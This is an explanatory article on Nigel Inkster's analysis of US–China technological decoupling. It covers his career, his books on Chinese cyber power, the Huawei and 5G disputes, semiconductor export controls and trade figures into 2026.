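# Nigel Inkster on US–China Technological Decoupling

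## Nigel Inkster and the origins of the book

Technological decoupling is the partial or complete separation of two countries' technology supply chains, investment, research and standards. Writers began to apply the term widely to the United States and China in the late 2010s. For decades, Chinese factories had assembled electronics that American firms designed, and much of China's economy ran on American chips and software. In 2018 Washington began trying to loosen those ties with tariffs and with export controls, which ban or require a license for the sale of specified goods, software or know-how abroad.

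Nigel Inkster, a retired senior officer of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), wrote *The Great Decoupling: China, America and the Struggle for Technological Supremacy* (2020) for general readers. In it, he argued that the two powers were heading towards separate technological systems and that their contest would shape the geopolitics of the century. He came to the subject from Chinese studies and intelligence work, and the book grew out of his earlier, narrower one about Chinese power online.

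### Career

Inkster took a degree in Oriental Studies (Chinese) at St John's College, Oxford, and then spent 31 years in MI6, according to the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace's profile *Nigel Inkster*. He retired at the end of 2006 as assistant chief and director of operations and intelligence. In 2007 he joined the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think-tank, where he directed work on transnational threats and political risk, and later on cyber security and future conflict.

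Through the cyber post, he became involved in unofficial diplomacy. "Track 1.5" talks mix serving officials with outside experts, while "Track 2" talks include only outsiders. Both let governments hear ideas without committing to them. Inkster led a Track 1.5 dialogue on cyber security between Britain and China, took part in a similar one between Europe and China, and joined Track 2 discussions of military cyber security among Americans, Chinese and Russians. From 2017 to 2019 he also sat on the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international panel that drafted norms of restraint for states online.

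Since 2017 he has been director of geopolitical and intelligence analysis at Enodo Economics, a London consultancy that specialises in China's economy. Whether he still has a role at IISS is unconfirmed. *Mr Nigel Inkster*, a profile from SOAS, the University of London's school of Asian and African studies, lists him as a Senior Advisor to the institute, as does his publisher, Hurst. The course platform edX, in its biography *Nigel Inkster*, dates his IISS work from 2007 to 2017, and Enodo also describes that work as past. A biography on the bookselling site AbeBooks, *Nigel Inkster*, reconciles most of these accounts by saying he worked there full-time until 2016 and then in an advisory role. He very probably left the staff in 2016 or 2017 and kept an adviser's title for some years afterwards.

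### *China's Cyber Power* (2016)

Inkster started research on his first China book around the end of 2014, when Western newspapers were full of stories about Chinese hackers stealing company secrets. In September 2015 (December in Inkster's own account), Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage, and the stories dropped out of the headlines. Inkster's book, *China's Cyber Power*, a short volume in the IISS's Adelphi series, came out in mid-2016.

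Inkster treated the industrial espionage as real and devoted a chapter to how and why it happened. But he thought the larger challenge was China's use of its growing technical capabilities to reshape the global cyber domain in its own strategic interest. In *The Great Decoupling* (2020), a post for the SOAS China Institute's blog that shares its title with the later book, he wrote that China was doing this through diplomacy, espionage, propaganda and "national champions", large state-backed companies such as Huawei that could create "facts on the ground".

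The reasoning starts from two weaknesses that China's leaders saw in their own position. *China's strategy to become the world's strongest cyber power*, Inkster's 2017 article for the New Statesman, describes both. One was political, because the internet could carry ideas into China that challenged the Communist Party's legitimacy. The authorities responded with firewalls to filter foreign content, rules for service providers, and censorship by software and by very large numbers of people. Chinese users dodged the filters by replacing banned words with others that sound the same, but Inkster judged that the authorities were winning. In 2000 Bill Clinton had compared Chinese efforts to control the web to nailing jello to a wall. Inkster replied in the later book that a decade on "Chinese walls were covered in jello", a line Macwhirter quotes in *The Great Decoupling*, a review for the Glasgow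 newspaper The Herald.

China defends these controls with the doctrine of cyber sovereignty, which holds that each state has a recognised right to police the online content that crosses its territory. Recognition is a foreign-policy goal because, although a government can censor without anyone's permission, it gains a good deal if other states accept the practice as legitimate and write it into international rules. Beijing wanted states to decide how the internet is run, whereas the United States and its allies preferred to leave this to a loose mixture of companies, engineers, civil-society groups and governments.

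Inkster expected this view to appeal to poorer countries, partly because Chinese firms were building their networks. In *China's Cyber Power* he pointed to a 2015 cyber-security pact between China and South Africa as a sign that commercial engagement was turning into political support. He was more careful about whether China also used African networks for spying, writing that there was "no hard evidence to support this proposition" but that it would scarcely be surprising. Katzenellenbogen quotes the passage in a review for the defence news site defenceWeb, also titled *China's Cyber Power*.

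The other weakness was China's dependence on Western, and largely American, technology. China relied so heavily on Windows XP that Microsoft had to make an exception for it when the company announced the end of support in 2014. The government's remedy was "indigenous innovation", a push to develop Chinese substitutes. The government encouraged Chinese companies to buy Western technology start-ups, and by Inkster's figure they spent $22 billion on them in 2014. It also hoped to leapfrog the West in newer fields such as artificial intelligence and quantum computing.

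The best-known statement of that policy is Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in May 2015. The plan prioritises ten advanced sectors, including information technology (chips among them), robotics, aircraft and electric vehicles. It aimed for Chinese producers to supply 40 per cent of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025, with help from subsidies and state investment funds. Chinese leaders could regard this as insurance against a foreign supplier cutting them off. American trade officials read the targets as a programme to push foreign companies out of the Chinese market, and used the plan in their case for tariffs in 2018. Beijing soon stopped advertising the name but kept the policy.

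Robert Śnitko, reviewing the 2016 book in *Nigel Inkster, China's Cyber Power, Routledge, 2016*, complained that Inkster never defines cyber power, gives few examples of Chinese intelligence operations, and passes over the distribution of power in Asia. The missing definition matters because any judgment of China's strength depends on what one counts. In 2017 Inkster wrote that China was passing from a "large" cyber power to a "strong" one. Four years later IISS, his own institute, found that only the United States had world-leading capabilities in every aspect of the cyber domain and put China in the second tier. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) reported this result alongside a Financial Times headline placing China at least a decade behind. The ranking is hard to reconcile with any claim that China had caught up. It does less to weaken Inkster's main argument, since a country with second-tier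 capabilities overall can still win allies for its internet rules and build other countries' networks.

### Writing *The Great Decoupling*

Inkster began the new book in the middle of 2019. He has called it "in some ways a follow-up" to his first, but he wrote the first for specialists in strategy and policy and the second for a general audience, with much more history. Inkster thought that Western policy-makers lacked the background to make sense of Chinese behaviour. He described this with the intelligence historian Christopher Andrew's phrase "historical amnesia", though he added that in China's case they had mostly never known the history.

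Inkster's first book already contained a short version of this story in 2016. Routledge's later printing, *China's Cyber Power* (2018), opens with the point that China's technology had brought it to the edge of an industrial revolution by the early fifteenth century, and with the question of why that revolution never came, which the historian of science Joseph Needham made famous. *The Great Decoupling* uses this history to frame the whole book. In its account, China had long been a leading technological power, but it missed the Industrial Revolution, lost status and a sense of itself as a result, and has struggled to recover both ever since.

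The trade war between China and the United States, which began in 2018, was still escalating when Inkster started writing, and the COVID-19 pandemic followed in early 2020. He wrote that October that together they sent an already fractious relationship "into free-fall". He had to rewrite parts of the manuscript, though he kept its basic structure and orientation. The larger change since 2016 was in the book's subject, which had shifted from who sets the rules of the internet to which country would lead in advanced technology generally, as cooperation between the two countries was giving way to competition.

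Inkster does not consider himself a professional Sinologist, despite what he called an excellent grounding at Oxford and a government career that dealt largely with China. He is not a technology specialist either, "though I know just about enough to be dangerous". He could draw on practical experience from the unofficial talks with Chinese and Russian counterparts, China's annual World Internet Conference, and seminars at a Chinese military technical university. He also warned that judging China's technological position relative to America's is "more art than exact science", in part because Chinese commentary swings between exuberance and sobriety. This background gives more reason to trust him on how Chinese officials think about technology than on how soon Chinese engineers will master a particular one.

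### Structure and editions

In *The Great Decoupling*, a review for the journal Digital Policy Studies, Ndzendze (2024) describes the book's twelve chapters in order. The first four are historical and cover China's long tradition of science and invention, its early dealings with the West, its entry into the digital world, and the rise of Xi Jinping, who brought a fragmented internet policy together under a leadership group for cyber security. The fourth also compares Chinese data law with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Inkster found the two largely similar, except that the Chinese state reserves the right to access personal data that affects national security, the economy or "the people's livelihood".

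Chapter five is about the techno-security state, which uses advanced technology to monitor society and protect its rule, and treats technology as a matter of security. The idea joins the two weaknesses described in the 2016 book, because the Party uses cameras and censors to guard against its own citizens and domestic software to guard against foreign suppliers. Inkster's examples, as Macwhirter reports them, include round-the-clock video surveillance with AI in every significant public space, and text messages telling people they have been fined for jaywalking or littering. Inkster also found that the public widely accepted such control.

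The same chapter covers the social credit system, which was a patchwork of blacklists, company records and local pilot schemes, some of which gave points to individuals. Macwhirter's review describes a digital scorecard for each of 1.4 billion citizens. No such national score existed, and Inkster may not have described it that way.

Chapter six covers the intelligence services, and chapter seven covers China's wider ambitions, including the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building infrastructure abroad. Chapter eight is about digital technology as an instrument of foreign influence, for instance in the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards. Chapter nine covers the modernisation of the armed forces, and chapter ten covers China as a high-technology superpower. Despite the book's title, decoupling itself takes up a modest share of the text. Relations with the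 United States become the main subject only in chapter eleven, more than 190 pages in, and chapter twelve discusses what China's rise means for the Western liberal order.

Hurst scheduled the hardback for 17 December 2020, and some catalogues list it under 2021. The paperback followed on 25 May 2023. Enodo, advertising Inkster (2023), *The Great Decoupling*, calls it a revised edition, but neither Enodo nor Hurst explains what Inkster revised. Hurst gives both editions the same description and a length of 304 pages, which suggests the changes were light. The Irish bookseller Easons lists the paperback at 328 pages, enough for a new preface or an extra chapter if the figure is right. The sweeping American controls on chip exports of October 2022 would have been an obvious subject for an update, but that is a guess. Ndzendze's page references and most of the published reviews are to the first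 edition, so critics have mostly assessed the argument Inkster made in 2020.

### A changed view of Chinese espionage

Inkster has become much more alarmed about spying since 2016, when he tried to put the topic in proportion. In 2017 he believed that American threats of sanctions had persuaded China's leaders that hacking for company secrets was "no longer worth the candle", and that the noisy, duplicated break-ins of earlier years had become far less common.

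By 2022 Inkster was describing a broader problem with China. In *China and the West*, an essay for The New York Times, he recalled that during his three decades in MI6 the service never saw China as a major threat and worried more about Soviet expansion and terrorism. He now called China "an intelligence state", where the Party treats gathering and guarding secrets as a job for the entire nation, and wrote that its covert operations threatened to overwhelm Western security agencies. He cited the domestic security service MI5, whose investigations of suspected Chinese activity had increased sevenfold since 2018. Much of what concerned him went beyond ordinary espionage, including the patient cultivation of local politicians who might rise to higher office and well-paid positions for influential Westerners who would then argue for policies that suited Beijing.

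In January 2024 Inkster told the i newspaper that China was running "industrial-scale cyber espionage operations" against advanced Western countries and also sending out more human spies, and that its intelligence services seemed to face no political constraints. Vickers-Price (2024) reported the interview for The Independent in *Ex-MI6 boss voices fears over British intelligence blind spot with Beijing*. Inkster said that MI6 was short of Chinese-language expertise and of historical and cultural knowledge, which he blamed partly on the "golden era" of British–Chinese relations that ministers were proclaiming in 2015. He acknowledged a large effort to fix this but expected it to take time.

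His confidence in 2017 that the commercial hacking had subsided for good reason looks premature by his own later account. His explanation of the motive hardly changed. He wrote in 2022 that the Party needs foreign technology to keep the economy growing fast enough to prevent social instability, and that Xi has urged "asymmetrical" means of catching up. He did not think good spies would settle the contest, pointing out that the Soviet Union had them too and lost the Cold War because its governing ideals failed.

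## Why Inkster expected the two countries to separate

Inkster argued that China had lost its standing in the world by missing the Industrial Revolution. Its leaders saw advanced technology as the way to regain that standing, but they did not want to depend on American companies for it. He expected the United States to try to restrain a rival that was catching up. By 2020, after two years of trade war and the start of a pandemic, he thought little was left to keep the two countries together, and he expected technological decoupling to follow.

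### What decoupling means

Inkster treated decoupling, the separation of supply chains, investment, research and standards, as a matter of degree. In the abstract for a talk at SOAS, he called it "a progressive technology disengagement" that could be total or partial. Bateman (2022), in the Carnegie Endowment report *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”*, judged that partial decoupling was already well underway. In the report's foreword, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt asked whether "partial" meant cutting 15 per cent of the ties or 85 per cent, and wrote that he found little consensus in Washington.

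A trade war is a fight over tariffs and market access. Governments can settle one and leave supply chains much as they were, and they can restrict technology without imposing tariffs. The American conflict with China has combined tariffs with technology restrictions. Capie, Hamilton-Hart and Young describe the dispute as having partly turned into a "tech war" since 2018, with both governments putting security ahead of economic gain. That should make it harder to settle, since a government can trade a tariff cut for soybean purchases more easily than it can bargain over a security threat.

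De-risking means reducing dependence on a rival in selected sensitive sectors while other trade continues. It overlaps with partial decoupling, and the same export control can serve either policy. The two policies differ in how far the government intends to go in cutting ties.

A cold war is a long hostility between rival powers, usually with allies on each side, that stops short of direct fighting. The American and Soviet blocs had little to decouple because their goods, finance and technology were already largely separate, as Policy Circle's *US-China rivalry* points out. The United States and China are much more entangled. Robin Niblett, a former director of the think-tank Chatham House, calls their contest a new cold war, but he also holds that "a complete U-turn is impossible for both" economies, according to Oxford Political Review's *The Cold War Trump Won’t Play* (2026).

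Inkster's view of the cold war comparison is unclear because Ndzendze's review attributes two positions to him. Early on, Ndzendze reports Inkster's argument that this is no mere new cold war and looks more like Britain and Germany before the First World War, or the United States and Japan before Pearl Harbor. Later, Ndzendze writes that Inkster's final chapter "essentially asserts" that a second cold war has begun. In the sentence quoted as evidence (p. 245), Inkster writes that China's rise has raised serious questions about whether the Western liberal order is fit for purpose, but he does not mention a cold war. He does not use the label in his 2020 blog post or his SOAS abstract either. Most likely, Inkster rejected the comparison and Ndzendze read it into a chapter about rival systems. Inkster's preferred parallels are more alarming, since both pairs of countries traded heavily with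 each other and still went to war.

### Technology and national recovery

Inkster wrote in *Huawei and the Great Decoupling* (2020) that China produced 30 per cent of the world's economic output at the start of the nineteenth century. He also credited it with a quarter of all inventions, including the four that Francis Bacon supposedly said had ushered in the modern era: paper, printing, the compass and gunpowder. (Bacon did not list paper.) According to SETA DC's *Event Summary* (2021), he told the Washington office of a Turkish think-tank in May 2021 that China was responsible for half of the world's engineering inventions. Nobody can measure such shares precisely, and his argument does not depend on them.

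Inkster's explanation emphasises how fast China fell. In his account, the country turned inwards in the fifteenth century and forgot much of its earlier science. It could not resist when Western powers led by Britain forced it to open to trade. China had regarded itself as the centre of the world, but Western newspapers were soon calling it backward.

If he is right, China's leaders value advanced technology for more than its economic return, and foreign pressure is unlikely to make them give it up. But this does not explain why they would want to separate from the United States. For decades China pursued the same recovery by integrating with the West. In *The Great Uncoupling* (2021), a review of the book for the Morning Star, Carlos Martinez writes that the Party identified information technology as a "strategic high ground" in the early 1980s. China then used its cheap labour to earn foreign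 currency, import technology and learn from it. Inkster thought China excelled at developing and applying technology that others had created. A country with that strength has a good deal to lose from being cut off.

### The Party's fear of the internet and American suppliers

The motive for separation comes from the two weaknesses Inkster had described in 2016: the internet's power to spread subversive ideas and China's reliance on American technology. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency collected data from American internet companies and spied on foreign networks. The leaks gave Chinese officials public evidence that the US could use American technology for surveillance. Inkster told the SETA audience that China became less comfortable with its dependence as its own capabilities grew, particularly after the leaks.

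China's cyber defences were poor. Ndzendze notes that the country ranked 27th in the cyber-security index of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, behind Croatia and Turkey. Many Chinese users ran pirated copies of Windows and so could not get its security updates. In 2014 Xi reportedly said that national security depended on cyber security (p. 80).

This is the best-supported part of Inkster's argument, because Chinese policy matches it. James Kynge of the Financial Times, speaking at a Chatham House webinar early in Joe Biden's presidency, said that the split had started earlier in China than in the West. He preferred to call it "bifurcation" because "decoupling" sounded too definite. He cited a report that the memory-chip maker YMTC had 800 people working full-time on removing foreign suppliers from its supply chain, down to the screws. On the same panel,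 Yu Jie of Chatham House read China's five-year plan differently, as preparation for the worst that the United States might do. On that reading, China could pursue self-reliance without wanting a break.

Reviewers have accused Inkster of opposite biases in his treatment of China. Martinez finds him pro-Western and complains that he writes as if China alone could not be trusted to solve problems that many countries share. For instance, Inkster warned that technology for running cities efficiently could also be used for social control, a concern Martinez calls "hardly unique to China". Macwhirter thought the book read "more like a charge sheet than a dispassionate assessment", though he judged its central message sound. Hurst's website quotes only the praise.

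Others have complained of mocking asides about the United States and of too much trust in Chinese claims. One example is the claim that Chinese internet companies simply outperformed American ones in China. The government deliberately stifled foreign competition, and its former internet chief, Lu Wei, once said there would be no Alibaba if China had not blocked Google. Both complaints can be right, since an author can be harsh about the Party's politics and generous about Chinese business. The blocking of Google matters more to the argument, because it means Beijing had begun separating the two countries' internet industries well before Washington turned to export controls.

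### America's response to a rival

Martinez gives the fullest summary of what Inkster expected from Washington. The United States, unable to accept China on a level playing field, would move investment elsewhere, clamp down on Chinese investment at home, deny China knowledge and resources, and press its allies to do the same. Martinez's wording puts the blame squarely on the Americans. In Inkster's more balanced SOAS abstract, China believes that the United States is thwarting its legitimate aspirations, while the United States sees those aspirations as strategically destabilising and tries to limit Chinese access to technology that relies on American intellectual property.

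Other writers agree that Washington did much to cause the separation. Bateman calls the US government "a primary driver" and traces the change to the mid-2010s, when China's growing strength and behaviour alarmed American leaders just as more of them came to see technology as a contest between states. The shift began under Obama, went much further under Trump and largely continued under Biden. The law made it easy because officials only had to invoke loosely defined concepts such as "national security". By 2022 they had used only a small fraction of most of their powers. Ryan and Burman go further in a paper on the sanctions against Huawei, calling Washington the driving force behind the tech war.

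American motives are more disputed. Kynge thought the United States was acting because it was scared of losing a technological lead it had held for more than a century, but he also thought its complaints about stolen intellectual property had some basis. He quoted an estimate of annual losses between $225 billion and $600 billion, and said nobody knows the true number. The investor Fred Hu, then a director of the Chinese financial company Ant Group, blamed politicians who did not understand technology and said American tech leaders thought decoupling was "lunatic".

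Inkster's book also refers to the "Thucydides trap", the political scientist Graham Allison's idea that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The book does not discuss the idea's weaknesses, though historians have disputed both Allison's choice of cases and his reading of them. The argument is stronger without it, because Bateman's account of the policies and the people behind them explains the American restrictions without a general law of history and allows that later governments could choose differently. Inkster seems to have thought they could. In the SETA talk, he said that to succeed, the United States would have to accept that Chinese technology would dominate in some areas.

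### The trade war and the pandemic

Trump's first administration had no single China strategy. According to Ndzendze, Inkster described departments pursuing separate policies in the belief that it was "open season on China" (p. 232). American direct investment in China still grew by 1.5 per cent during the trade war, because some firms moved production there to serve Chinese customers and avoid China's retaliatory tariffs.

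Inkster treated Covid-19 as the event that made the separation irreversible. Macwhirter reports Inkster's view that China did not create the virus but tried to cover up the outbreak and was slow to inform the World Health Organization. The pandemic turned American opinion against China, while criticism within China gave the Chinese Communist Party a motive to direct anger abroad. Inkster concluded that the two countries "now seem to be on an irreversible track towards divergence and decoupling" (p. 239).

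Ndzendze objects that the book's claims are untestable because it has no scientific method. The objection is partly fair here, because the sentence gives no date or threshold, so a small loss of trade and a near-total break would both count as divergence. Inkster also admitted that it was "hard to predict exactly how a technology decoupling might play out", since the technologies do not develop in a straight line (p. 251). He can consistently be confident that the two countries will separate while being unsure how, but that leaves little to check. Prediction was a small part of the book, and a reader on Goodreads complained that only about the last ten pages look ahead.

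Inkster would reply that he was mainly trying to supply the historical context he found missing from Western writing on China, and Ndzendze gives him credit for that. Readers can check an explanation of Chinese leaders' thinking against the historical record without waiting to see whether a forecast comes true.

### What separation would cost

Inkster expected the two countries to separate but did not want them to. He warned of slower innovation and of the two countries needlessly duplicating capabilities, and possibly even networks. He also feared a series of security dilemmas, in which each country's precautions look like threats to the other and provoke more precautions. The United States, he wrote, "might end up isolating itself", with weaker growth, less relative power and less security.

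Inkster cited an estimate of the cost by Apjit Walia, a technology strategist at Deutsche Bank. Martinez reports it as the $3.5 trillion cost of a total technology decoupling from China. As FX Empire quotes him, however, Walia estimated that a "full-blown cold war" could cost the global information and communications technology sector more than $3.5 trillion over five years, through lost sales in China, the relocation of supply chains, and the need to work with two sets of standards. China accounted for about 13 per cent of the sector's revenue, or $730 billion a year, according to WRAL TechWire's *The global battle over tech could cost $3.5 trillion*. The estimate works out at roughly $700 billion a year, nearly as much as the sector's entire sales in China. It describes an extreme case, not the partial separation that has happened so far.

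Inkster wrote that other countries would also face the challenge of "manoeuvring between these two behemoths". Incompatible standards would make this harder, because a government that builds its networks to one standard may find it expensive to buy from the other side later. Capie and his co-authors likewise describe companies and governments that do not want to take sides.

Martinez thinks Inkster recognised these dangers but still legitimised decoupling by repeating cold-war tropes about China, when he should have urged Western politicians to take another path. Inkster hinted at such a path in the SOAS abstract, where he wrote that much would depend on whether both countries were willing to consider measures to reduce the risks. He did not say there what the measures might be, so Martinez's complaint is partly fair. The Financial Times reviewer wrote, in an extract that Hurst prints, that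 Inkster "does not appear at all certain that the west will prevail".

### How irreversible the separation has been

Trade has moved sharply in the direction Inkster expected. Lazzaro (2026), writing for S&P Global, found that American imports from China fell by nearly 30 per cent in 2025, to about $308 billion, after falling by only 9 per cent between 2015 and 2024. Total goods trade between the two countries was $414.7 billion, and investment continued to shrink, according to Congressional Research Service findings reported by Legis1. Tariffs caused much of the drop, but the US-China Business Council's *Tariffs and Diversification Push US-China Trade to 16-Year Low* also attributes it to a longer decoupling trend.

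The decline continued into 2026. Imports from China in the first quarter were 40.7 per cent lower than a year earlier, and China fell to fourth among America's suppliers, behind Mexico, Canada and Taiwan, according to Global Trade Magazine's *U.S. Imports from China Drop 40.7% in Q1 2026* (2026). Imports then rose slightly, from $67.7 billion to $72.2 billion in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *United States* (2026). Taiwan's rise is more relevant to technology than these totals are. In December 2025 the United States imported more from Taiwan than from China for the first time in decades, which Bloomberg Law's *US Imports More From Taiwan Than China for First Time in Decades* (2026) linked to demand for AI chips and servers.

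The American figures probably exaggerate the separation. China's own statistics put two-way trade in 2025 at $559.7 billion, $145 billion more than the American total, according to Yicai Global's *China-US Trade Holds Firm Despite Declining Dependence After Trump Tariff Push*. Importers who understate values to avoid tariffs may account for some of the gap. PolitiFact (2026) noted that more Chinese goods also appear to be reaching the United States through third countries. Even by China's count, though, the US share of its foreign trade fell to 8.8 per cent, from 11.2 per cent a year earlier. Goods trade is also only a rough measure of technological decoupling, because it includes products such as furniture and leaves out research and standards.

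The two governments' behaviour in 2025 is the strongest challenge to the claim that the separation is "irreversible". Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) argue in *Chips & tokens at the fault lines* that each country can now do the other so much economic harm that neither dares to separate much further. The United States controls technology that China needs to make advanced chips, while China processes about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in motors and weapons.

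In April 2025 American tariffs on Chinese goods rose to 145 per cent and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125 per cent. China also began to require export licences for seven rare earths. In May the two sides agreed to cut the tariffs, and in August Washington allowed Nvidia and AMD to sell some chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. The truce nearly collapsed in the autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it, and ten days later China announced its broadest export controls yet. On 30 October, at a summit in Busan, South Korea, both sides agreed to suspend the new measures until November 2026.

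Natalucci and Rebucci compare this to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. They argue that if the United States had held all the leverage, China would have made concessions or retaliated only for show, but it matched each American step until both stopped. These events fit their theory well, but they also prompted it, so they are a weak test of it. The chip sales still count against the view that security restrictions are beyond bargaining, because Washington relaxed some of them during trade talks.

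Inkster's SOAS abstract describes American pressure on Chinese access to technology but does not mention any comparable Chinese hold over American industry. That hold has slowed the separation without reversing it. Imports kept falling after Busan, and both governments kept their legal powers to restrict exports. Natalucci and Rebucci expect the balance to last several years, but it would break down if the United States could process enough rare earths for itself or if China could make chips as good as the West's. Each government is working towards its goal and has more reason to hurry now that it has seen what the other can withhold.

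## Dependence on a rival's technology: 5G and semiconductors

Before rare earths became part of the bargaining, the dispute was mainly about two other dependences. Many countries relied on the Chinese company Huawei for mobile-network equipment, including fifth-generation (5G) equipment. China relied on foreign semiconductors, or chips, and on the foreign machines and software for making them. Inkster wrote about both dependences, which turned out to be closely connected because Huawei needed advanced chips for its network equipment and could not make them itself. Washington could therefore weaken Huawei's hold on other countries' networks by cutting off its supply of chips.

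### How a 5G supplier gains leverage

A mobile network has an edge and a core. At the edge, antennas and base stations exchange radio signals with phones and other devices. The core consists of the central systems that identify users and direct their traffic. The company that supplies this equipment normally also writes its software and updates it for years.

A supplier of 5G equipment may be able to access data on the network. It could hide a backdoor in the software, or its government could learn of an accidental flaw and exploit it before anyone fixed it. A supplier could also disrupt the network by sending a harmful update, or by withholding updates and spare parts. According to *Going it Alone* (2025), an article from the Washington think-tank CNAS, American officials feared that Beijing could one day use Huawei equipment to disrupt its enemies' economies and armed forces. The stakes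 seemed higher than with earlier networks because 5G would connect factory robots and weapons as well as phones.

Switching from Huawei to another supplier was expensive for a country that already had Huawei's older equipment. Operators built their first 5G networks on top of 4G ones, and one maker's 5G equipment often did not work with another's 4G equipment.

Suppliers also compete to shape technical standards, because a company whose designs enter a standard can collect patent fees and sell compatible products early. Inkster's book discusses a more ambitious attempt, "New IP", which Huawei and Chinese state bodies proposed to the International Telecommunication Union in 2019. They wanted to redesign the basic rules for moving data across the internet, arguing that the existing ones would not cope with uses such as holographic calls. Western critics feared that the new rules would build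 cyber sovereignty into the network itself by making it easier for a government to identify users and cut them off. The proposal met strong opposition and never became a standard. Huawei's size did not help it much, because a standard needs the agreement of rival companies and governments.

### Britain's reversal

Huawei was already in the headlines by December 2018, when Canada arrested its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States. Inkster (2019) wrote about the company in *The Huawei affair and China's technology ambitions*, published in the February–March issue of the IISS journal Survival. In 2021 he gave a detailed account of Britain's dealings with Huawei in a Japan Economic Foundation magazine.

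In 2005 BT chose Huawei as one of several suppliers for a £10 billion network upgrade. Inkster calls it a mobile network, but the programme mainly concerned BT's fixed lines. He describes the choice as purely commercial. Huawei had a reputation for reliability and charged much less than Western competitors, largely because of state subsidies, and nobody gave serious thought to security. In 2010 the government set up a centre in Banbury where experts from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, helped test Huawei's components and software.

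The testers never found a backdoor in Huawei's equipment. Inkster says they never expected to, because a single discovery would have ruined the company's business across the West. They did find poor engineering, and in 2019 they reported "significant technical issues" and could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

The government still planned to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the equipment at the edge of the 5G network, and none in the core. Inkster describes this plan sympathetically. Excluding Huawei would cost several billion pounds and delay 5G, and Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung could not increase production fast enough to replace it. Their products also contained Chinese components, which British experts could not inspect the way they inspected Huawei's. China was already breaking into British systems through existing flaws, so it had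 little reason to compromise its own company's equipment for espionage.

American technical experts agreed the plan could work, according to Inkster, but American politicians would not accept it. CNAS reports that John Bolton, then Donald Trump's national security adviser, feared that if Washington could not persuade Britain, it would not persuade anyone else in Europe. The United States threatened to share less intelligence and lobbied Conservative politicians who, in Inkster's words, "understood nothing of the technology". Britain announced limited approval in January 2020 but withdrew it on 14 July, ordering operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

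In between, Washington had restricted Huawei's supply of advanced chips. Inkster calls this a "face-saving get-out clause" for ministers who were really giving way to political pressure. That is probably too dismissive. The pressure was real, but Britain's cyber-security agency also argued at the time that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, which would make them much harder to vet.

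In his article that summer, Inkster wrote that the decision ended whatever "Golden Era" there had been between Britain and China. Beijing had threatened consequences but not yet imposed any.

### The evidence against Huawei

Hawes, a legal scholar at the University of Technology Sydney, examined the American case against Huawei and found the evidence "surprisingly thin" (Hawes 2022). He focused on a 2012 report by the intelligence committee of the House of Representatives. The committee doubted that Huawei was independent of the state, but employees own about 99 per cent of the shares through a union fund and elect the body that chooses the board. Huawei has a Communist Party branch, but Hawes thinks its managers have turned it into a training centre for staff. He traced the claim of deep military ties to a think-tank report that relied on one speculative magazine article from 2000. The Chinese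 military accounted for less than 0.1 per cent of Huawei's sales.

He was equally unimpressed by the espionage allegations. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had used a Huawei software update to plant malicious code in an Australian network in 2012. The Australian companies denied it, and the reporters found no evidence that Huawei's leaders had known.

This is a good case against the claim that Huawei has spied for China. It is weaker against the fear that the Party could force Huawei to spy in a crisis, because a government saving that access for an emergency would want the company to keep a clean record. Hawes replies that Chinese companies often resist Party orders that threaten their business. But refusing an intelligence service during a confrontation with America would take more courage than evading a regulation. Hawes accepts that a ban may be prudent, though he objects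 that it gives a false sense of security, since hackers regularly break into networks that contain no Huawei equipment. Inkster had made much the same point about Britain.

Governments also disagreed about whether they could contain the risk. Australia excluded Huawei in 2018 because its signals intelligence chief, Mike Burgess, believed that "the distinction between core and edge collapses in 5G networks". Britain planned to keep Huawei at the edge of its network, which would not have protected the core if Burgess was right.

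### How chip controls work

Each stage of chip production depends on a few dominant suppliers, and a government that can influence one of them can hold up the whole process. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a report by the Washington think-tank CSIS, explains how the American controls apply to design, manufacturing and tools.

Engineers design chips with specialised software. All the mature software for 7-nanometre chips came from American companies, and since 2020 the US government has forbidden them to renew Huawei's licences or send it updates. (Nanometre figures are labels for generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same area.) But software is easy to copy, and industry officials told CSIS that Huawei had most likely used a pirated version.

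The design then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The most important is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which is outside normal American jurisdiction. But under the "foreign direct product rule", Washington can require an American licence for a foreign-made chip if the factory used American technology to produce it, as every 7-nanometre factory in the world does.

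China can build its own foundries, but the foundries need machines to print circuits and to deposit, etch and inspect layers of material. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so Washington needed the Dutch government's help to block their sale to China. Controls on spare parts and maintenance can also hurt a factory that already has its machines. Most of these machines can make both older and newer chips, so controls aimed only at advanced chips are hard to write. In December 2020 Washington restricted sales to SMIC, China's leading foundry, of equipment "uniquely required" for advanced chips, and suppliers could truthfully say that their equipment did not fit that description.

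AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. US controls have cut Chinese companies off from the latest versions made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Washington can also restrict the finished processor, as it does with the best chips from Nvidia, the American market leader.

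### "Kneecapping" and the silicon shield

Inkster discussed these issues in *Semiconductors*, a 2022 episode of The Spectator's podcast about China. He described the two countries as "kneecapping" each other's efforts while both spent heavily on their own companies. The programme's summary calls the American measures "relatively effective". It also cites an estimate, not attributed to Inkster, that domestic production met only 20 per cent of China's demand for chips, against the Made in China 2025 target of 70 per cent. The episode came out before the much broader controls of October 2022, so the favourable assessment was based on earlier measures, above all those against Huawei.

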